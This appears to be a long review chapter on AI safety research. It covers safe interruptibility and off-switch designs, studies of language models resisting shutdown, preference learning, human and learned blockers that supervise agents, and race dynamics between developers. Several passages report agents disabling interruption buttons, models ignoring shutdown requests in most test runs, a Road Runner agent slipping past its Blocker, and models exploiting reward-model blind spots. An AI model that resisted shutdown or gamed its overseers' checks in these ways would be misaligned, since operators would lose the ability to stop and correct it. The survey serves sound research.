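In a deterministic environment, one wrong prediction is enough to rule out a candidate for good. The agent can therefore only move down the list, and it can never move past the true environment, so it eventually stops. But it may stop too early, at a false environment, and so follow a policy that is worse than the best one. To discover the mistake, it may need to take a particular series of actions without a break, which interruptions make rare.

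In the original design, the agent begins a spell of random actions at time t with probability 1/t. Orseau and Armstrong found that θ would then have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), which reaches 0.9 only after a number of steps with more than 9,500 digits. They made the agent explore more often, with a probability that falls roughly as 1/√t. This allowed θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and reach 0.9 after about 22,000 steps. Long enough unbroken spells of exploration keep occurring, so the agent eventually abandons any false model of its environment that would keep reducing its reward. Exploration still becomes rare enough that the average reward lost to it falls to zero.

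The agent is therefore safely interruptible in the weak sense, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody could build it, because no computer can carry out the calculations it requires. Orseau and Armstrong offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, and it does show that great ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which is about agents that take account of everything that could affect their goals, because this agent is designed to always plan as if nobody will interrupt it again.

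### Three questions they left open

The first question Orseau and Armstrong left open was whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. In March 2016, while their paper was under review, Armstrong wrote that it was generally not too hard to find a method to suit any particular agent. In the paper, he and Orseau were more cautious and named policy search as a doubtful case. A policy-search algorithm adjusts the whole policy and keeps the changes that increase reward, and it need not estimate the value of each action. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this doubt was justified for the simplest policy-search methods. These methods score a policy only by the total reward it collects, so a policy scores higher if it avoids interruptions that would reduce its reward.

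Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing the guarantees. With the slower schedules, an agent might ignore some commands for a very long time.

Their last question concerned interruptions that the agent should expect. Suppose the warehouse closes at two o'clock every night and its staff switch the robot off for an hour. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will ever switch it off again, so it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought that preparing for scheduled interruptions might require "a completely different solution".

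## What did the interruptibility result leave unsolved?

Most people heard of "Safely Interruptible Agents" through news coverage in June 2016, which left out these open questions. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* described it as research on pulling the plug on self-learning machines. According to ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*, the button would stop an AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule humanity. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* described a safely interruptible AI as one that people could shut down "no matter what". MIRI's staff called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished.

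The phrase "the big red button" came from the paper's own abstract, which mentions an operator pressing it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". The difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch, and Orseau and Armstrong had proved only that this is possible for some agents.

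### A button that sometimes fails

Motherboard's description is wrong even for agents that pass Orseau and Armstrong's test. While θ, the chance of obeying, is below 1, the agent sometimes ignores the button, which it must do to learn. A robot that ignores one in a hundred commands to stop at a cliff edge does not have an emergency stop in the usual sense. Readers raised this problem as soon as the paper appeared, and Orseau and Armstrong replied that they were still working on θ.

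El Mhamdi and colleagues thought the problem less serious than it looks, because the slow schedules for θ allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If interruptions were rarer, θ could rise faster. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison objected that engineers would have to find a workable schedule by experiment. Both points seem fair. The formulas guarantee that the agent learns eventually, but they don't specify how often a particular robot must ignore interruptions to learn its job in a month.

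Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can avoid this problem by training an agent without interruptions until it has learned the best policy, and only then adding the button. Such an agent can obey every time. The method doesn't help with an agent that keeps learning as its surroundings change, which was the case they cared about.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. Before then, the agent may follow a bad policy, including one that avoids the button. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can always get back to any situation it has been in. This assumption fails if the agent can permanently destroy its off switch, so the proof doesn't cover the case that drew the most concern in newspapers.

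Like Armstrong's earlier indifference method, the interruptibility method gives an agent no reason to keep its off switch working. The proofs also don't cover an agent that plans around its off switch. One reader imagined an AI that learned about off switches online and attacked its makers in case they had installed one. The reply was that such an AI badly needs an off switch. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone build one that works.

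### Testing the result in a small warehouse

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), including Orseau, tested interruptibility at DeepMind on agents that use neural networks instead of tables. Their test worlds were grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. In one, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it must enter a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can first take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more on average, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

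They trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a more complex agent based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. But they first had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption forced it to take, not the one it had chosen.

Another of their worlds shows a drawback of this indifference. An agent heading for a gold coin worth 50 points can stop to drink some whisky worth 5. If it drinks, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values each situation by the best policy it could follow there, without accounting for how the whisky will keep it from following that policy. With Sarsa's update rule, Rainbow learned to walk past the whisky. Langlois and Everitt later proved more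 generally that agents that ignore changes to their actions also fail to notice and avoid damage to themselves.

### Learning from somebody else's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that safe interruptibility can fail when several agents learn together. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, which keeps both cars moving fast. Bob's car was never interrupted, but its behavior makes Adam afraid to use his brakes, even though they still work.

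In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced Orseau and Armstrong's definition with one that requires agents to still try every action and to update their estimates in a way that doesn't depend on the interruptions. Q-learning agents that can see everyone's actions meet this standard, while agents that see only their own do not. For example, suppose two agents that see only their own actions each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. If interruptions push the second agent towards 1, the first scores less and less often when it chooses 0, although the rules haven't changed.

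The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any of them has been interrupted, and to have them all discard that step. Discarding data can bias the sample when the choice of what to discard depends on how an action turned out. Here it depends only on the situation and the actions taken, so the remaining data are a fair sample. If the group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, though, interruptions may still push it towards one of them.

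### Hiding the interruption

Riedl and Harrison proposed hiding interruptions from the agent. When someone presses the interrupt button, software replaces the robot's sensor readings with a simulation and sends the agent's commands to a virtual body, while a person steers the real robot to safety. The agent continues to earn reward in the simulation, so the interruption causes no loss for it to learn from. Before the agent regains control, a copy of it that has stopped learning moves the real robot back to where it can earn the most reward.

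They tested this in a grid where an agent earned 10 points for each step on a work square and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person regularly walked past and pressed the button. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to disable the button and earned 9,945 points over 1,000 steps. The agent probably didn't count the moves the person forced on it as its own actions, so this is probably not a counterexample to Orseau and Armstrong's result. With the simulation, the agent left the button alone and earned 9,967 points, the maximum possible, although its real body spent 263 steps away from the work square. Without the walk back, it still left the button alone and earned 9,758, but in a slightly different layout it disabled the button every time.

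The simulation has to be very good, because if work were easier there than in reality, the agent might learn to seek interruptions. Riedl and Harrison also concede that they have no general proof, and that nothing is guaranteed if an agent can inspect and change its own circuits or code. The method therefore depends on fooling the agent, and is least reliable for the most capable agents.

### A robot with a reason to wait

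At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design in which a robot would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. A perfectly rational person knows U and stops the robot only if U is negative. What the robot gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is:

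Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected benefit of waiting for the person's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the action if it is bad.

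This argument depends on the person judging well. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 in this example and is still best. But a robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and only 8.5 from waiting, so it will bypass the switch. Sometimes it should, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Unfortunately, a robot that is confident but mistaken will bypass the switch for the same reason.

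Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because it then couldn't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available to the robot. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself what to do.

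Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their work complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's. They asked when a robot would let people switch it off, while Orseau and Armstrong asked whether switching it off would spoil what it learned.

### Do language models stop when told to?

Language models can read an instruction to stop but may not follow it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sceptically reviews the evidence that they resist shutdown. In the most thorough study the paper discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers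 told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad therefore doubts that the models would resist a clearly explained request, and notes that nothing in the task was dangerous. This is a reasonable reading of one experiment, but a safety measure is weak if it depends on careful wording.

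Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models much more widely. They inserted requests to stop into records of programming and other computer work, using six kinds of request and 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of work. In a smaller set of runs, the models had no way to check. The researchers also hid fake requests in files that the models read while working, to see which would stop when they shouldn't. These are the results for command-line tasks:

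| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

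Making a model more suspicious of requests to stop protects it from sabotage but also makes it harder to stop. The signature check greatly reduces this conflict, though not for every model. Suspicion was the most common reason the models gave for carrying on with these tasks. In tests based on real developers' sessions, however, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models put the task first. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a reason to hurry.

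These figures measure only what a model does after it receives the request. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that talked its operator out of making the request would get a perfect score.

### How well the 2016 assumptions fit

Orseau and Armstrong's assumptions fit these systems poorly. Orseau and Armstrong also suggested a digitally signed message as a trigger, but in their design the interruption overrides whatever the agent has chosen. Biyani and colleagues' models receive the message and then choose how to respond, so obedience depends on the learned policy, a case the 2016 proofs don't cover. An operator can still kill the program that runs the model, but that works only while the model can't interfere.

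The proofs also assume an agent that returns to every situation repeatedly, and long conversations rarely repeat. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are closer to A2C than to Q-learning. Most models don't learn from interruptions while in use, so the bias that Orseau and Armstrong removed is unlikely to explain why some keep working when interrupted. Their warning still applies during training, because developers who score interrupted runs as failures may teach the model to avoid being stopped.

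Recent theory has returned to the agent's goals. Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also worked on *ShutdownMod*. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences, so designers might try to build agents that also care about the tampering itself. Thorstad also compares a machine to a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. The comparison suggests that an agent could prefer to keep working only as long as nobody tells it to stop.

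*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert an agent's goal into one that makes it shut down on command without trying to prevent or cause the command. This changes the reward, which Orseau and Armstrong had left alone. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have so far made agents considerably less useful, and that developers need better evidence of how much agents resist shutdown before they can judge whether the loss of usefulness is justified.

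## Can machines learn human preferences and accept human supervision in training?

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a robot's owners had already given it the right reward. Owain Evans and his collaborators worked on how a machine could learn what people want and how a person could keep it from doing serious damage while it is learning. Evans (2017) presented these as two halves of one goal in his January slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*.

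### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described ways to do this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Russell later proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, because designers would not have to write the values out.

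A common version uses Bayes' rule. The program starts with a probability for each possible reward function R. It then multiplies that probability by how likely a person with that reward would be to take each action a that they actually took in each situation s:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Ng and Russell assumed that the person they were watching acted optimally, and still found that many reward functions fitted the person's behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because someone who cares about nothing can't make a mistake. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour look much better than the alternatives.

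People also make mistakes. Programs usually account for this by assuming that a person's errors are random and that better options are chosen more often, with the chance of choosing an action proportional to e^(α × expected value). If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, the person chooses the best option more reliably. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that many human errors are not random. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that treats smoking as this person's preferred option will predict the smoking very well but get the person's values wrong.

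### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues modelled two causes of systematic error. One is ignorance, such as not knowing that a shop has closed. The other is inconsistency over time, which they described with hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest form of this discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. If each step is a day, someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

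The main example is Alice, who is walking across a grid of streets to find lunch. She sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in there instead. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to where she started.

As a made-up example, suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and lunch at the café is worth 18. At the start, the café is eight steps away and the nearer doughnut shop is five steps away in another direction. The café is worth 18/9 = 2 to her and the doughnut 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes another doughnut shop, and when she is one step from it, the café is still three steps away. The doughnut is now worth 10/2 = 5 and the café only 18/4 = 4.5, so she gives in.

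A program that assumes Alice plans consistently can explain this route only as random error. If she had wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking. Evans and colleagues' program assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of a person: what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how random their choices are. If Alice knows which shops are open, the program infers that either her choices are very random or she didn't foresee the temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. With the numbers above, lunch at the café would have to be worth between 15 and 20.

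Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice "naive". Beth, whom they call "sophisticated", has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The program can also infer Beth's preference from her detour. If the program is uncertain about what Beth knows, though, another possible explanation is that she was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

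### Would people reach the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues then gave the same puzzles to people, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in familiar situations. In their first experiment, 120 participants learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated several explanations for each route, and gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

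A second experiment didn't specify what the walker knew or liked, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. They often suggested that the walker didn't know about a doughnut shop or preferred one to the other. The program and the participants had the same three leading explanations for each route, and both ranked ignorance and simple preference as more plausible than temptation.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A program that ignores temptation would infer that the walker prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the participants judged that the walker prefers the café.

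The agreement in the third experiment is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues give the 54% a margin of error of 7 points, but with one answer from each of 50 people, a 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with random guessing. The experiment also compares a share of people with one program's degree of confidence, and the two could match by chance. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain choices by temptation and ignorance.

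Alice and Beth are fictional, so none of the experiments could show that the program was right about what a real person wanted. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a better standard than other people's guesses, and that they had tested the method only in a very simple world.

In early 2017, Evans also finished an online textbook on the approach, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, written with Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It starts with single decisions and builds up to long plans made by people with biases and limited knowledge. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, readers can edit and run the code for each model in their browser.

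### Other ways to misread a person

A program that allows for temptation can still misread people in other ways. Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, another machine-learning researcher, described several in an online post in early 2017. If someone keeps forgetting a password and has to reset it, a program that doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Or suppose an attacker hits a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Someone has to decide whether a reflex counts as a choice before a program can learn anything about the pilot's values from a video of this.

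Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a program that modeled her as rational apart from random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program inferred that her choices had been very random, and its estimate of whether she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

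More data may not correct such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that models the goal roughly correctly, but makes small errors about how the work leads to it, might predict less accurately. Designers who choose the program with the better predictions may therefore choose the one that is wrong about the person's values.

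According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to infer their preferences either. A person who always walks to the café might want to get there, or might want to avoid it but plan so badly that they always end up there. People reject the second explanation because of what they already know about one another, and a program would have to acquire that knowledge.

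A later paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), cites Evans and colleagues as an example of one remedy, adding detail to the model of human behaviour by hand. According to its abstract, real behaviour is much more complex than any model then in use. Evans and colleagues showed that a program can allow for a bias once someone has described it, but nobody has a complete list of human biases.

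### A program between the agent and the world

An agent may do harm before it has finished learning, whatever it is learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) looked for a way for a person to prevent such actions that would work with any learning algorithm.

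One proposal is to put a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. The agent's observations, rewards and actions all pass through this program, which can change them on a person's instructions. The person doesn't need to know how the agent learns, so researchers can try a different agent without redesigning the supervision. The drawback is that the agent can't query its supervisor in useful ways, and the supervisor can't adapt the advice to what the agent has already learned.

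Suppose an agent is crossing a grid in which it gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 200 for falling into lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the action, keeps the agent on the same square and deducts at least 200 points, so the agent is less likely to try again. Abel and colleagues want the agent to learn from the interruption, which is the reverse of safe interruptibility.

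Abel and colleagues considered a supervisor with only approximate knowledge, whose estimate of each action's long-term value is never wrong by more than β and who blocks every action that seems more than 2β worse than the best one. If β is 5, the supervisor blocks anything that seems more than 10 points worse. The best action is never blocked, because at worst its estimate is 5 points too low and a rival's is 5 points too high. An allowed action can really be up to 20 points, or 4β, worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this limit for everything the agent goes on to do, but their proof covers only one action at a time, and an agent that keeps making 20-point mistakes can lose far more than 20 points in total.

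The researchers tested the idea with a simple program that blocked certain actions in place of a human, because supervising an agent takes so much work. In Catcher, a game like a simplified Pong, the program kept the agent from moving its paddle above a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unblocked agent had learned to play almost as well as a blocked one, but its total score over the whole period was about five times worse. In a taxi game, the program stopped the agent from dropping off a passenger in the wrong place, which helped two learning algorithms learn faster.

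### Two interns and three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used real people as supervisors. Saunders and Sastry, both interns at FHI, watched agents learn three Atari games and stopped them from taking actions the team had defined as catastrophic. FLI's grant to Evans helped pay for the work.

The scheme has three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocks the action, substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty.
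2. The researchers pause the game and train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never stops supervising.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without supervision | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
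| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | More than 10,000 catastrophes; about one per 200 frames | About one per 10,000 frames |

The agents learned to play well despite the blocking. The Pong Blocker also worked without retraining on several other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

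When Saunders and colleagues gave other agents heavy penalties for catastrophes but didn't block them, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Once an agent has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, all its new experience is of safe play. As its network adjusts to this experience, the agent gradually forgets why it was avoiding the zone, tries it again and has to relearn to avoid it. In Pong, a trained agent still attempted about one catastrophe in every hundred games, but it attempted none when the researchers switched off further learning and made it always take its favoured action.

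This is a good argument for permanently supervising agents that keep learning. But the catastrophes were easy to prevent, because in each game a person could change the agent's action at the last moment. A speeding heavy lorry is a harder case, because braking may not prevent a crash once it is obviously coming.

### The agent that waited for the Coyote

In Road Runner, the player is a bird running from a coyote. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then replays an easy stretch instead of moving on to the harder second level. It therefore has an incentive to cause the deaths that the Blocker is supposed to prevent.

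The first Blocker seemed to work for most of the training, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This probably looked so different from the deaths in the training data that the Blocker didn't detect it. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the labels on the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained it. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table. Careless labelling was evidently a large part of the problem, but even the corrected rate would mean about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

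An agent can get past the Blocker without understanding it. Because the agent tries actions at random and repeats whatever earns more reward, it will tend to find any gap in the Blocker's training that lets it earn more. In Pong, by contrast, the agent gained nothing by entering the forbidden zone. The method is therefore least reliable where a catastrophe would earn the agent the most reward.

### How long would a person have to watch?

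Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. This comes to about four and a half hours of human supervision.

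The time was short only because the agent kept making mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. A similar problem arose in Space Invaders. After a person blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed at the left edge and never went near the other two. Collecting examples for all three would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

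Harder games would take much more of a person's time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At the speed of the Pong supervisor, it would take about two and a half years. They concluded that their method would not scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

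In a shorter version of the paper the following year, Saunders and colleagues put more emphasis on the labour saved. Four hours of labelling in Space Invaders had replaced about 125 hours of watching. The shorter version leaves out Road Runner, so it reads as more of a success than the original.

The original paper suggests several ways to reduce the labour, such as having the agent look for catastrophes early on, or calling the person back only when the agent reaches somewhere unfamiliar. The second idea requires a program that never fails to notice a new danger, which may be as hard to build as a perfect Blocker. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders thought the most useful lesson was that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. He also thought the scheme could protect the supervisors, but only if they could block any action that would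 harm or manipulate them.

### Paying to see a reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, also treats human attention as the scarce resource. The agent earns rewards as usual but can see a reward only by asking, and each request carries a penalty. It tries to maximize its total reward minus the penalties. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward might be the patient's recovery, and measuring it might require an expensive test.

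With slot machines, the best plan is to pay for observations for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't pay learns nothing, so on the next turn it faces the same choice with less time left to use the information. Knowing when to stop is hard because a single observation rarely changes which machine looks best, so an agent that considers only the next observation will stop too soon. Under Krueger and colleagues' rule, the agent estimates how many observations it would take to change its choice of machine, and keeps paying while their cost is small compared with the expected loss from settling on the wrong one.

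In more complex environments, the agent also has to decide where information is useful. A chess player sees the opening position in every game, so there is no point in taking a penalty to learn its value. Krueger and colleagues tried several methods in small simulated worlds, and none did best everywhere. In one world with a high penalty for requesting information, never requesting it did remarkably well. They described the work as preliminary, and Schulze and Evans extended it in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018).

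### Training from human feedback since 2017

A month before *Trial without Error* came out, DeepMind (2017) described another way to train an agent using a small amount of human judgment. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent, and a neural network learned to predict which they would prefer. The agent then trained on the network's predictions instead of a hand-written reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback. Leike was one of the researchers. The two projects ran in parallel, and both trained a network to make judgments in a person's place.

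Developers now use similar methods to turn language models into assistants. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, they first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to give answers that people prefer. In this last step, a smaller network called a "reward model" usually scores the answers by predicting human preferences. Many developers add a further stage in which an ordinary program checks the result, for example by testing whether code passes its tests.

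Reward models save a great deal of labour, but the Road Runner problem persists. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists exploitation of a reward model's blind spots as a well-documented limitation of the method. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers can collect new human feedback on the improved model's answers and update the reward model. Saunders and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for the Blocker, in which humans would supervise the agent again as its behaviour changed.

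A program that checks answers can replace the learned judge, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way also find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Many tasks, such as writing a kind letter of condolence, have no such check.

For those tasks, developers still have to work out what a person's choice reveals. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people consider where an answer is leading and what the model could have done instead, rather than only scoring each answer and picking the higher one. Kim and colleagues got better results by building this into the training. This more realistic account of how people choose is the same kind of remedy that Evans and colleagues used for Alice, and it has the same weakness, since people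 may also choose in ways it leaves out.

Researchers are still trying to ask people fewer questions. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites several recent methods for choosing which answers to show people.

Direct blocking is now used mainly in robotics, where a mistake in training can break something. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites both FHI papers on human supervision, though that doesn't show that its method came from them. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a backup. According to the paper, most earlier systems of this kind require a human operator to do all the monitoring, decide when to step in and supply the correction.

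## Would competing developers cut safety to win?

Supervision and testing take time, and a developer that fears a rival may skip them. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening". Dafoe quoted the remark in *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for AI researchers. FHI's researchers called this pressure race dynamics and already had a mathematical model of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. FHI released the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

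### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

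The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ by several points, so one point seldom changes the result. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping every precaution if the strongest keeps all of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others.

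### Two teams that can't bear to lose

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and e is 1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

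s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Here s is 2 / (1 × 2) = 1. Both teams take every precaution, and there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of s = c / (en − e + 1), which is c/2 in this example. A weak team risks little by cutting safety because it will probably lose anyway, while a strong team will probably win and would rather win safely. The stronger team always wins, and the average risk of disaster is one in three.

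If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. If the leader set its safety at 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the rival almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the rival could catch up only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

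This leader therefore wins with a 70% risk of disaster. It would have run a 25% risk if each team had known only its own capability, and no risk if neither team had known any capabilities. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk when both teams' capabilities are public is 5/12, or about 42%.

### What makes the race more dangerous

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when one number in the example changes:

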